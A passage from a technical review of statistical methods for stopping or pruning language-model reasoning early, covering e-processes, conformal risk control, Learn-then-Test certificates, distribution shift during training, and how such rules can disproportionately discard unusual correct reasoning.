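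This happens because the probe's score doesn't take earlier checks into account. A prefix that has passed nine checks is more promising than one that has just failed its first, so its true value would be higher, but the probe gives both the same score. Choosing the point where the estimate is lowest then selects for the probe's errors as well as for bad prefixes.

An estimate that is calibrated at the stopping time is right only on average. In the earlier case where the rule discarded all 15 successes by an unusual method, the estimate could have been calibrated. Suppose 30 generations used that method, half of them would have succeeded, and the estimate put all 30 at 3%. If the rule discards them together with 470 ordinary generations that would all have failed, the success rate among the discarded generations is 3%, as the estimates implied. Even perfect estimates wouldn't always prevent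 such a loss. If the model rarely succeeds with a certain method, the true value may drop below the threshold as soon as the model starts using it, and the rule will then discard every success by that method while staying within its overall limit.

*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) describes a test for whether text carries a hidden statistical mark that a developer added during generation. With one common scheme, each token in text without a watermark yields a number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever probabilities the language model used. Because this distribution is known exactly, the gambler's odds are fair, and the detector can read a stream of text and stop at any point without losing its error guarantee. The distribution for successful reasoning isn't known, so a test for it has to use a model learned from examples of successful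 outputs, and the bets are only as fair as that model.

### Two methods that test for success

Sadhuka and colleagues do test the right hypothesis for pruning, namely that the final output is correct. Their false alarm is the same thing as false futility. A verifier, such as a process reward model, scores each step, and a classifier turns the scores so far into an estimated probability of success. The method then computes a ratio: how likely the scores are for a failing run, divided by how likely they are for a successful one. In terms of values the ratio is

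[(1 − Vₜ)/Vₜ] × [V₀/(1 − V₀)],

or the starting odds of success divided by the current odds. Among successful runs this too is fair or worse for the gambler. It allows a slightly higher threshold than V₀/Vₜ does for the same guarantee. With V₀ = 0.3 and a limit of 10%, a rule based on the odds can prune at 0.041 instead of 0.03.

The method sets V₀ to the success rate over all prompts and conditions the value only on the scores. Every run therefore starts with the same odds, so the rule amounts to a fixed threshold on the estimated chance of success. The rule can meet its error limit on average across prompts and still stop every run that would have succeeded on a hard prompt.

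The ratio also has to be estimated, and Sadhuka and colleagues tested Ville's threshold on the estimate, using a variant of the inequality that allows a few more rejections at the last step. The error rate stayed within its limit on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but exceeded it on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and on the mathematics problems in MATH. The excess could be small. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, the rule stopped 41% of the successful runs, while rejecting any run whose raw verifier score fell below 0.4 stopped 60%. One likely source of error is that the method trains a separate classifier for each step, so successive estimates need not behave like a martingale. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set their own threshold from held-out successful runs.

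Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, also start from the hypothesis that a run needs no intervention, but they bet on simple alarms instead of on a probability of success. An alarm might sound whenever an agent repeats an earlier action and the resulting tool call fails. A successful run can contain a few such events, so the method looks for a persistently high rate. At each step it multiplies the evidence by

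exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(λ)),

where *X* is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 otherwise, *p*₀ is a reference rate for successful runs and λ sets the size of the bet. If *p*₀ is 0.1 and exp(λ) is 6, an alarm multiplies the evidence by 4 and a quiet step multiplies it by 2/3. When alarms sound 10% of the time, the average is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, a fair bet.

The guarantee requires the average alarm rate to stay below *p*₀ in nearly all successful runs, and the method has to learn this from past runs. The method has proven limits on both kinds of error for future runs, assuming that these resemble the past ones and that the learned rules don't change much when a single run is left out. In a test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, a small coding agent solved 22 of 120 tasks without the monitor. The monitor stopped 3 of the 22 successful runs and 29 of the 98 failing ones, and saved 34%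 of the tokens. The false-futility rate was therefore 14%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 35%, so the experiment gives very little evidence about whether the guarantee is tight. The rule still did better than chance, since stopping 32 runs at random would have stopped about 6 of the successful ones.

### CES: drift in a signal

Most guarantees for stopping a single generation concern when the model has reasoned enough to answer correctly. The survey *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early-stopping methods as trying to identify this point. A method can do that well without estimating whether an unfinished attempt is hopeless.

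*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) addresses both questions with a method called CES. CES divides the reasoning into chunks at blank lines and makes the model give an interim answer after each one. Its main signal is stability, the number of consecutive chunks with the same answer, capped at eight and then smoothed. CES runs two streams of evidence on this signal. The *commit* stream grows when stability is above its slow-moving average, and CES returns the current answer when this stream reaches 1/α. The *abstain* stream grows when stability falls from one chunk to the next, and when this stream reaches 1/α, CES abandons the attempt and passes the problem to a fallback.

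Each stream multiplies its evidence by 1 + λφ after every chunk, where φ is the latest movement in the signal and λ is a bet of at most ½ that depends only on earlier chunks. In the abstain stream, φ is +1 for a fall and −1 for a rise. The first bet is zero because there is no history yet. If the signal falls seven times in a row from the start, each fall after the first multiplies the evidence by 1.5, bringing it to 1.5⁶ = 11.4, which is enough to abandon the attempt if α is 0.1.

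Ville's inequality limits how often the abstain stream gives up under the hypothesis that stability has no tendency to fall. That hypothesis doesn't cover every attempt that would succeed, because when a model corrects a mistake, its interim answer changes and its stability drops, which counts as evidence for giving up. Lee and colleagues state that the guarantee concerns the signal and doesn't limit wrong answers, although their conclusion describes the hypothesis as one under which stopping is "unsafe".

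The tests of CES covered 12 combinations of three models and four sets of mathematics problems. With half the tokens of a full run, CES averaged 57.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the best version of a competing method that sets its thresholds from 50 held-out problems. Full runs averaged 72.6%. When the methods could commit early but not abstain, the gap was much smaller, at 56.7% against 54.5%. The token counts include the interim answers, which would lengthen a full run by 45% to 85%.

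The error rates are far above α. Lee and colleagues counted the runs in which CES committed to a wrong answer when the full run would have ended with the right one. At α = 0.1, such runs made up 26% of all runs and 36% of the runs that would have ended correctly. At α = 0.01, the figures were 13% and 19%. The table shows the percentage of runs that would have ended correctly, averaged over the three models.

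| Problems | Correct runs lost, α = 0.1 | Correct runs lost, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 19% | 9% |
| DeepScaler | 35% | 19% |
| OlympiadBench | 38% | 19% |
| AIME | 54% | 29% |

These figures show how little α indicates about correctness, though they aren't false-futility rates, since CES returned an answer in each case. The same setting loses 19% of the correct runs on one set of problems and 54% on another. Lee and colleagues present α as a setting that transfers between models and problems without adjustment, which is true of the formula but not of the error rate. They report that errors become rarer in both streams as α decreases, so α can still be used to adjust the error rate.

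The assumption behind the commit stream is also usually false. If stability had no tendency to rise, the average evidence at the end of a run would be at most 1. The measured averages ranged from 158 to 1,118, which isn't surprising, since models tend to settle on an answer, right or wrong. Lee and colleagues offer a looser limit for this case, α times the average final evidence. Even with α = 0.01 and the lowest average, that limit is 1.58, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The abstain stream comes closer to meeting its assumption. Its average was below 1 for 8 of the 12 combinations, but above 100 for two of the combinations that used the largest Qwen model.

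### Information lift: knowing enough

In *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) compare a model with a weakened version of it, the skeleton, which might lack the examples or retrieved documents that the full model has. For each token they compute the *information lift*, the logarithm of the probability that the full model gave the token divided by the probability that the skeleton gave it, and set negative values to zero. Their method stops generation once an e-process built from the lift is large enough, and it aims to control the error of stopping before enough lift has accumulated.

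To measure that error, they let each output finish and called a stop premature if the answer at that point differed from the final one or the text broke off mid-sentence. With a limit of 10%, the rate of premature stops was 8.3% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 9.1% on HotpotQA. This definition counts a wrong answer as sufficient if it never changes, and only 76.8% of the stopped outputs on GSM8K were correct. Adding a check by a simple verifier, such as a calculator, reduced the share that had high lift but a wrong answer from 18.5% to 10.9% across the benchmarks they tested it on.

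The measured error rates are evidence that the rule works reasonably well on the benchmarks tested, but the guarantee has not been proved. The e-process requires the expected lift of each token, which is unknown, so the method uses a running average with added safety margins instead. Without those margins, the premature-stop rate on GSM8K was 12.4%, above the 10% limit. The main theorem also can't be right as stated. It limits the chance of stopping while the accumulated lift, relative to its expected amount, is below ε, and it is stated for every positive ε. If ε is large enough, every stop counts as premature, so the theorem would imply that the method stops at most 10% of outputs.

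A certificate of this kind is of little use in a pruning rule. High lift means that the full model has used information the skeleton lacks. A solution that is going well may still have low lift during routine algebra, because low lift means only that the two models agree.

### Certifying an answer across samples

Sequential tests can also determine when to stop drawing *new* outputs. In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, Singh and Chowdhury (2026) generate complete responses one at a time, group them by final answer, and stop when one answer has clearly won. They first adapt Wald's test to check whether the leading answer has a majority. This works well in practice, but Wald's guarantee no longer applies, because the two hypotheses are estimated from the same responses used to test them and because the leading answer can change along the way. They also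 attribute the loss of the guarantee to checking after every response, but Wald designed his test for such repeated checking.

Their second method gives every answer its own gambler, who bets that the next response will agree with it. The hypothesis for each answer is that the model gives it at most half the time. To limit the total error, an answer that appears later has to clear a higher bar. At α = 0.1, the first answer to appear needs evidence of 20, the second 60 and the third 120. Seven identical responses in a row are enough to certify the first. The number of responses needed is roughly

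log(1/α) / D,

where *D* measures how far the answer's frequency is from one half. At α = 0.1 that is about 6 responses for an answer that the model gives 90% of the time, and about 114 for one that it gives 60% of the time.

The proof correctly bounds the chance of ever certifying an answer without a majority. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, this happened at most 0.4% of the time at any setting of α. A majority answer can still be wrong, however. With up to 512 responses per problem, the method certified an answer for 65.2% of the problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. CITE, a competing method that certifies the most common answer even without a majority, certified an answer for 85.8% of the problems, and 83.7% of those were correct. CITE therefore certified more correct answers (72% of all problems, against 62%), but also many more wrong ones.

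Certifying the majority answer is reasonable for voting, because a much larger vote would return the same answer, but it can be the wrong target when the goal is to collect correct outputs. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. The test will probably certify the wrong answer after a few dozen responses and stop. This does not count as an error under the test's guarantee, because the wrong answer is the majority answer, but one in five of the responses not drawn would have been correct.

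## Setting the threshold from held-out generations

Developers can choose a threshold without a theory of how the value estimate behaves. They let a sample of generations run to the end and count how many of the successful ones each threshold would have discarded. They then use the threshold that stops the most generations while discarding an acceptably small number of successes. This works with any score, even one that isn't a probability, provided that later generations resemble the sample.

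### A limit on the average loss

The lowest estimate in each successful generation determines which thresholds would have discarded it, however often the rule checks. The errors at different checks can depend on one another in any way. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) makes the same point about its own guarantee, which treats a whole labelled solution as one example.

*StopLoss* sets its threshold by this kind of count. For a target rate ρ and *n* successful runs, it rounds ρ*n* down to a whole number *b* and sets the threshold to stop at most *b* of those runs. One of its calibration sets has 90 successful runs, so a 5% target would allow the rule to stop 4 of them. On average, the rule would stop slightly more than 5% of future successful runs. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 91 places in the combined ranking, and the rule stops it if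 it ranks among the worst five, which has a probability of 5/91, or 5.5%.

*Conformal risk control* removes this excess. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider any loss that is at most *B* and never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. They choose the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the *n* examples + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added *B* counts the next example as a certain loss. For false futility *B* is 1, so with *k* losses among *n* successes the condition is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. With 90 successes and a 5% target, the condition allows up to 3 losses, and at 3 the expected future loss is 4/91, or 4.4%.

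To see why this works, suppose the developers could already see the next success and chose the least cautious threshold that loses at most a share α of all *n* + 1 successes. Each of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of losing the new one would be at most α. The real threshold is at least as cautious, because the developers choose it as if the unseen success would be lost, and a more cautious threshold can't lose more successes.

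That last step fails for some other error rates, such as the pruned-success share, which can go up or down as the threshold falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss is not monotonic in the threshold, its expected value can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with the weaker condition that the chosen setting is stable when the data change slightly.

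The guarantee is an average over many calibration samples, and the threshold chosen from a particular sample can do worse. With 19 successes and no losses, the condition is just met, since 1/20 is 5%. But the chance that the chosen threshold loses more than 5% of future successes is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. With 59 successes and the 2 losses the condition allows, the chance is 43%.

### A limit with stated confidence

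Developers who will use one threshold for a long time may want assurance about that threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide it in three steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds, and for each one adopt the hypothesis that its false-futility rate is above the target.
2. Calculate a p-value for each, which is the probability of seeing so few losses if the true rate were exactly at the target.
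3. Certify the thresholds with small enough p-values, after correcting for the number tried.

Certifying a false-futility rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 generations that would have succeeded. If the threshold stops none of *n* such generations, the p-value is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at *n* = 59. Each one it does stop raises the requirement, and the less often the model succeeds, the more generations are needed in total.

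| Losses among the successes | Successes needed | Generations needed at a 30% success rate | At a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | about 200 | about 1,200 |
| 1 | 93 | about 310 | about 1,900 |
| 2 | 124 | about 410 | about 2,500 |
| 3 | 153 | about 510 | about 3,100 |

With 90 successes, conformal risk control allows 3 losses, while this test allows none. Good thresholds often fail the test, because even a threshold that loses 2% of successes on average has only a 30% chance of losing none in a sample of 59.

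Testing many thresholds raises the chance of certifying a bad one by luck. For 20 independent tests of bad thresholds at the 5% level, the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a 64% chance of certifying at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 100 thresholds, each then needs a p-value below 0.0005, which takes 149 successes without a loss.

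*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids most of this loss. Developers test the thresholds from the most cautious to the most aggressive, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. They can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. They must fix the order before looking at the calibration results.

The 95% confidence can be misleading because samples that certify nothing count as correct. Suppose the most cautious threshold on the list loses 6% of successes. With 59 successes, it passes only 2.6% of the time, so the guarantee holds, but every certificate issued is wrong. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) found this pattern in a simulation of certificates for accepting solutions that a verifier scores highly. The standard certificate failed in at most 0.3% of all calibration samples, but in up to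 69% of the samples where it certified anything. Developers can reduce this risk by including some thresholds so cautious that they almost certainly meet the target.

Like the earlier limits, a valid certificate covers only the average over all successes, not each kind of reasoning.

### Conformal Thinking

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) calibrates two thresholds for a reasoning model. At each blank line in the reasoning, the method has the model give an interim answer and computes a signal, such as the model's confidence in that answer. The model stops and returns the answer if the signal reaches the upper threshold, and gives up on the question if the signal falls below the lower one.

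The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens. A fixed one would catch only runs whose confidence drops, whereas on a hopeless problem confidence may simply hover. After ω tokens of a budget of *B*, the threshold is

l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB))),

an S-shaped curve from *l* to *u*, where *c* sets its steepness and *s* its position. A model whose confidence doesn't keep up with the curve has to stop.

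The upper threshold controls the share of all questions on which the model stops early with a wrong answer, including questions it would have got wrong anyway. The lower threshold controls the average loss from abandoning questions. For a question abandoned at step *t* of *T*, the loss is the fraction of steps from *t* to *T* at which the interim answer would have been right. Wang and colleagues average this over all questions and count zero for those the model doesn't abandon.

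The false-negative risk can be far below the false-futility rate. Suppose the model would solve 30 of 100 questions and the rule abandons 15 of those 30. If the model would have had the right answer for the last fifth of the remaining steps on each of those 15, the false-negative risk is 15 × 0.2/100, or 3%, while the false-futility rate is 15/30, or 50%. The false-negative risk gives the least weight to solutions that arrive late, which may be most of the solutions on hard problems.

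The loss can also rise when the rule waits longer before abandoning a run. If a run of 100 steps has the right answer from step 81 onwards, abandoning it at step 1 gives a loss of 20/100, or 0.2, and abandoning it at step 61 gives a loss of 20/40, or 0.5. The guarantee requires the average risk to move in one direction as the setting changes, which Wang and colleagues assume.

To choose the thresholds, they add a margin to the loss measured on *n* validation questions:

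√( log(1/δ) / 2n ).

A setting is acceptable if the sum is below the target, and they keep the acceptable setting that wastes the fewest steps. They choose the upper threshold first and then the lower one. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for one setting chosen in advance. They try a grid of settings and mention correcting for multiple tests as an option, but they don't apply the correction, so the stated confidence doesn't strictly apply to the setting they select.

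In the main test, Qwen3-8B answered 1,011 AIME problems, and the researchers drew 40 random splits with 50 validation problems each. The risk on the remaining problems often exceeded the target without the margin, especially for the lower threshold, but stayed below it when the margin was included. At 95% confidence and 50 problems, however, the margin is 17 percentage points, so no setting can meet a target below 17%, even with zero measured loss. Meeting a 5% target this way would take 600 problems, compared with 59 for the exact test.

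Giving up saved more tokens when the model could solve fewer of the questions. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME with the science questions in GPQA to get solvable-to-unsolvable ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. When most questions were solvable, the upper threshold alone provided most of the token savings. When at least half were unsolvable, confidence in many runs never reached the upper threshold, so those runs used the whole budget unless the lower threshold stopped them. Adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

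Wang and colleagues also assume that giving up doesn't affect the upper threshold's risk. They show that the share of wrong answers among *answered* questions would rise if the rule abandoned proportionally more right answers than wrong ones. Giving up can't raise the share of wrong answers among all questions, which is how they first define the risk, because it never creates a new early answer. They tested only mathematics and science because existing signals don't work well for less structured tasks.

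### A certified token budget as the baseline

A rule that saves tokens compared with full reasoning may still do no better than cutting every question off at the same length. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compares the two kinds of rule, certifying both with Learn-then-Test. The *static budget* stops every question after the same number of tokens and asks for an answer. The learned rule, LearnStop, requests interim answers at up to 14 points and stops when a small classifier predicts that stopping is safe.

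Both rules had to limit the questions that full reasoning answers correctly and the early answer gets wrong to 5% of *all* questions. Full reasoning was right on about 62% of GPQA Diamond questions, so this limit allows early stopping to lose about 8% of the correct answers. A model that was right only 5% of the time could lose all its correct answers and still meet the limit. Dong and colleagues study only rules that return an answer, not rules that give up.

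Over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the static budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and LearnStop saved 22.7%, but results varied widely between combinations.

| Setting | Static budget | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 33.4% | 19.2% |

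LearnStop does best when the number of tokens needed to reach the right answer varies widely between questions. On GPQA Diamond, for a tenth of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually got right, the answer settled only after roughly 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A static budget has to be long enough for those questions, while LearnStop can stop sooner on others. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget gained from the 18–41% of questions that full reasoning got wrong, because it stopped every one that exceeded its length and stopping them early can't lose a correct final answer.

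Four rules that each use a single signal, such as confidence or agreement between successive answers, were certified together and saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 settings. Such signals sometimes indicate high confidence in a wrong answer, so only a very cautious threshold passes the test. A simple probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states saved about as much as the static budget on MATH-500 but much less on MMLU-Pro.

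The better choice also changed with the risk limit in 8 of the 15 settings. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend certifying both kinds of rule on the same calibration questions and using whichever uses less compute. Testing each kind at half the error level raises the minimum number of calibration questions from 59 to 72. Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond had only 99 calibration questions, and there the stricter test helped cut the saving from 19.2% to 7.6%.

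The choice of test mattered even more. LearnStop's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9% when Dong and colleagues replaced the exact binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality. For a pruning rule, the equivalent baseline would be a plain length cap that meets the same false-futility limit.

### New prompts

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration examples and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Learn-then-Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that they are independent draws from the same distribution. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model used in the loss must stay fixed. Developers therefore can't calibrate on the generations they used to train the value estimate.

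Several generations from one prompt aren't a fair sample of what happens on new prompts. For example, 59 successes from 6 prompts give good evidence about those 6 prompts but little about new ones. Drawing one generation from each prompt avoids this problem. If 30% of generations succeed, it takes about 200 prompts to get 59 successes this way.

When the data change, Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the expected loss by α plus *B* times the sum of the distances between each calibration example's distribution and the new example's. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With 100 calibration examples, a distance of 0.01 from each adds up to 1, and the bound becomes useless. If the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler bound holds. The threshold is then fixed before the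 new example arrives, so the expected loss is at most α plus *B* times the distance between that distribution and the new example's. With a distance of 0.1, a 5% false-futility rate could still rise to 15%.

Actual changes of task can do much more damage. Dong and colleagues took rules certified on one benchmark and used them on another with the same model, in 44 pairings. The static budget and LearnStop each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 pairings, with losses as high as 50.8% and 45.0% of all questions, respectively. Most failures came from moving to a task with longer reasoning. For example, going from GSM8K to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B raised the loss to about 22% for both rules. In the opposite direction, the rules usually stayed within the limit but saved fewer tokens than they could have. The static budget saved 6.7% of tokens, while a newly calibrated one would have saved 24.3%.

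Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairings. But with 25 or 50 calibration questions, no early stopping rule could pass, so the model had to reason to the end every time. With 200, the static budget saved 19.1% of tokens, compared with 23.8% using all the available calibration questions.

Lee and colleagues calibrated Conformal Thinking's thresholds for Qwen3-8B on AIME, then applied them to other models and other mathematics problems. With 50 validation problems, strict targets were often impossible to meet. At looser targets, the transferred thresholds were too cautious and wasted tokens. Lee and colleagues had an interest in this result because they developed CES, a competing method that needs no calibration set. The difficulty with strict targets also isn't specific to transfer, since the 17-point margin rules them out on the original task too. The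 excess caution is consistent with what Dong and colleagues found when rules were moved from long reasoning to short.

Wang and colleagues report a better result in their own test. The risk stayed below the target when they calibrated on AIME and tested on GPQA, and when they did the reverse. Their wide margin may partly explain this. But they found that the lower threshold worked less well when the test problems needed longer reasoning than the validation problems.

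### A model that changes during training

Reinforcement learning changes the model with every update, so a threshold calibrated on earlier rollouts is calibrated for an earlier version of the model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a similar problem for reward models trained on the starting model's outputs. If the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, its fit is generally the best available only at the first training step, and more data from the starting model doesn't solve this.

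*C-GRPO* (2026) recalibrates its thresholds every Δ training steps. It derives an upper bound on the threshold error that grows in proportion to √Δ, while the calibration overhead per step falls as 1/Δ. If the total to minimize is *a*√Δ + *b*/Δ, the best interval is (2*b*/*a*)^(2/3), so cutting the overhead of each calibration to an eighth justifies calibrating four times as often.

The formula doesn't give the size of the error. Bounds of this kind start from the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old one's and adds up over tokens. A divergence of only 0.001 per token comes to 5 over a 5,000-token output, which allows a total variation distance of almost 1, the maximum. The value estimates may change far less than that, but developers have to measure the change.

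In one encouraging measurement of this kind, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge's estimated probabilities of correctness over 100 steps of training Qwen3-1.7B, using 25,600 samples per run. The average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout. But the judge scored answers, and a prefix's value, unlike an answer's correctness, depends on the model that continues it. An old estimate can therefore become too low as the model learns to recover from bad starts.

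Li and colleagues hold the stopping rate steady in ESPO, but the error rate can still change. If the success rate rises from 30% to 80%, only 20% of rollouts fail, so a rule that stops 25% must stop at least 6% of the rollouts that would have succeeded, even with perfect estimates. To guard against poor early estimates, ESPO keeps the rule off until the critic's learning has settled, then starts from a cautious threshold.

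Rollouts that the rule isn't allowed to stop can provide fresh calibration data. In its GRPO experiment, *Divergent Paths* completes the first batch of rollouts for each new task so that its predictor has examples to compare with. It also has a setting that forces some rollouts in every later group to finish. Suppose a training step uses 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and one randomly chosen rollout per prompt always runs to the end. This loses a sixteenth of the savings. At a 30% success rate, it yields about 38 successes per step, so two steps provide more than the 59 needed for one certificate.

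Repeated certificates need more data. At 95% confidence each, as many as 5 in 100 recalibrations could certify a bad threshold. Keeping the chance of even one bad threshold below 5% across all 100 requires 149 successes per recalibration, or four steps of data. At a 5% success rate, the same 128 rollouts yield only about 6 successes per step, so a single certificate takes ten steps of data and the stricter one takes 24. Because the model changes at every step, those data come from different versions of it.

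## Which correct reasoning is discarded

A pruning rule that discards only 5% of all successes can still discard most of those that use one unusual method. Suppose 9 of the 15 successes discarded in the example of 1,000 generations used that method.

| Route | Would succeed | Discarded | False-futility rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 285 | 6 | 2.1% |
| Unusual | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| All | 300 | 15 | 5% |

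A guarantee on the overall rate at which early stopping discards successes doesn't prevent the losses from being concentrated in one group. The overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the successes. Under a 5% limit, a group that supplies 10% of the successes can lose half of its own, and a group that supplies 5% or less can lose them all.

### What it takes to protect a group

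Certifying the unusual route separately takes 59 successes, as many as certifying all routes together, but all 59 must come from the unusual route. Only 1 success in 20 does, so developers need about 1,180 successes. At a 30% success rate, that means about 3,900 complete generations, compared with about 200 for the overall certificate. A route that supplies 1% of the successes would require nearly 20,000. A looser limit requires far fewer generations. Certifying that the unusual route loses at most 20% of its successes takes 14 unusual successes with no losses, or about 930 generations.

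Severe losses are easier to detect than to rule out. If developers finished all 1,000 generations in the example, they would see that the rule had marked 9 of 15 unusual successes for discarding. The 95% interval for that rate is wide, from 32% to 84%, but all of it is well above 5%.

An estimate that is calibrated at the stopping time can still be wrong for each group. An estimate is *calibrated within a group* if, among the group's prefixes that receive a given estimate, the share that would succeed if continued equals that estimate. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 generations take the unusual route, and the rule discards 75 of them along with 425 usual ones, all with an estimate of 3%. If continued, 9 of the 75 unusual prefixes (12%) and 6 of the 425 usual ones (1.4%) would have succeeded. The estimate matches the overall success rate of 3%, but it is a quarter of the true rate for the unusual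 group and about twice the true rate for the usual one.

Better calibration would help here, because a rule with a 5% threshold wouldn't discard prefixes with a predicted 12% chance of success. The rule would still discard a route that really does succeed only 3% of the time. To keep successes by that route, developers would have to give it a separate, lower threshold, set from held-out successes by the same route, and run many failed attempts to completion.

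For either remedy, developers must define "unusual" before they look at the losses. Otherwise, they could define a group to fit any set of discarded successes and find that the rule had lost 100% of it. To adjust the estimate or the threshold, they also need a definition that applies to a prefix, since the rule acts before the solution is complete. They could have a second model name the method, measure how improbable the text is, or measure how far its activations are from those of other outputs. These definitions pick out different groups. For example, a rambling version of the standard proof may be improbable token by token, while a new idea may be expressed in ordinary phrases. Some methods also can't be recognised until well into the output, possibly after the rule has acted.

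### Why unusual work can look bad early

The most direct reason correct reasoning is discarded is that stopping rules use token probabilities as a signal. ESPO stops a rollout partly because the model has been choosing tokens to which it assigned low probability, and an unusual line of reasoning probably contains more of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ESPO can stop a rollout at a correct step where the model was merely uncertain. They also note that when the model is confident in a wrong step, the signal stays close to zero and the rule is slow to react. Both errors favour familiar reasoning. ARROL's developers report that text in which a model reconsiders its own work also tends to get low confidence.

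Scarce training data has a similar effect on learned estimates. If a probe can't distinguish the 15 unusual successes from 485 failures, its best estimate for all 500 is a 3% chance of success. More training examples might allow it to distinguish them, but unusual successes are by definition rare in the training data.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) gives some indirect evidence about unfamiliar problems. It compares beam search guided by a learned value model with sampling complete solutions, counting a problem as solved if at least one solution is correct. With 32 solutions each, the search solved 23.9 percentage points fewer of the hardest MATH problems than sampling. When problems of that difficulty were left out of the training data, the gap grew to 32.8 points. With a process reward model guiding the search instead, the gap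 grew only from 37.8 to 39.1 points. The generator was also trained without those problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scorer's errors.

Some correct work also scores poorly at first and improves late. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) measured this in neuroevolution, in which a program breeds neural networks over many generations. A stopping rule ended any run whose fitness was still below a threshold at the third generation. This saved 41.6% of the computation but lost 8 of the 83 runs that would have succeeded (9.6%), all of which started slowly and reached high fitness later.

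A slow start alone wouldn't matter if the stopping rule used the true value. An approach that succeeds half the time has a value of 0.5 from its first line, even if nothing useful appears until the last page. Slow work is more likely to be discarded when the estimate relies on visible progress, as the fitness rule does. Methods that stop and return the current answer have a related weakness. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* reports that stopping too early was the main failure for most of these methods on two models. In most of those cases, the correct answer first appeared only near the boundary that the survey examined.

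Scorers that rate a solution by its worst step have trouble with backtracking. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a process reward model on this principle, but notes that the principle fails when a later step can correct an earlier one. A solution can then contain errors and still end correctly, and a scorer that carries the penalty forward will mark it down for an error that a later step corrected.

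*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) isolates a version of this problem. The researchers trained small transformers to solve puzzles such as graph colouring by deciding at each point whether to continue or backtrack. The right decision depends only on the current partial solution, because two searches that reach the same partial solution have the same options left. But the trained transformers made different decisions depending on how the search had reached that partial solution. When the researchers blocked attention to earlier decisions, the difference disappeared.

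They suggest that language models that search over their own reasoning may have the same fault, but they didn't test this. The comparison is also imperfect, because a language model's next step depends on everything it has written so far. A messy history can lower the model's real chance of success, and a value estimate should then take the history into account.

A model can reach its final answer by returning to an idea it had abandoned. The ARBOR study of puzzle-solving looked at cases where a model went back to a branch it had earlier rejected. On logic puzzles, the rebuilt step led to the model's final answer 33.4% of the time if the rejection had been a mistake, and 1.1% if it had been right. On arithmetic puzzles, the rate after mistaken rejections was only 2.0%.

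### Labels from a model that can't finish the route

Many value estimates and process reward models learn from sampled continuations, so their labels depend on what the sampling model can complete. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared such labels with human judgements of whether each step was correct, using continuations from seven models. The labels agreed with the human judgements on only 61% to 67% of steps. A larger model didn't help. Continuations from a 32-billion-parameter model gave 63% agreement, compared with 66% for a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model.

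A correct step gets a bad label if the model fails later for some other reason, and a wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects the mistake. In one solution, a reward model trained on these labels gave 40 out of 100 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. In another, it gave 89 to a step that wrongly treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The base conversion is routine, so noisy labels can also harm ordinary work.

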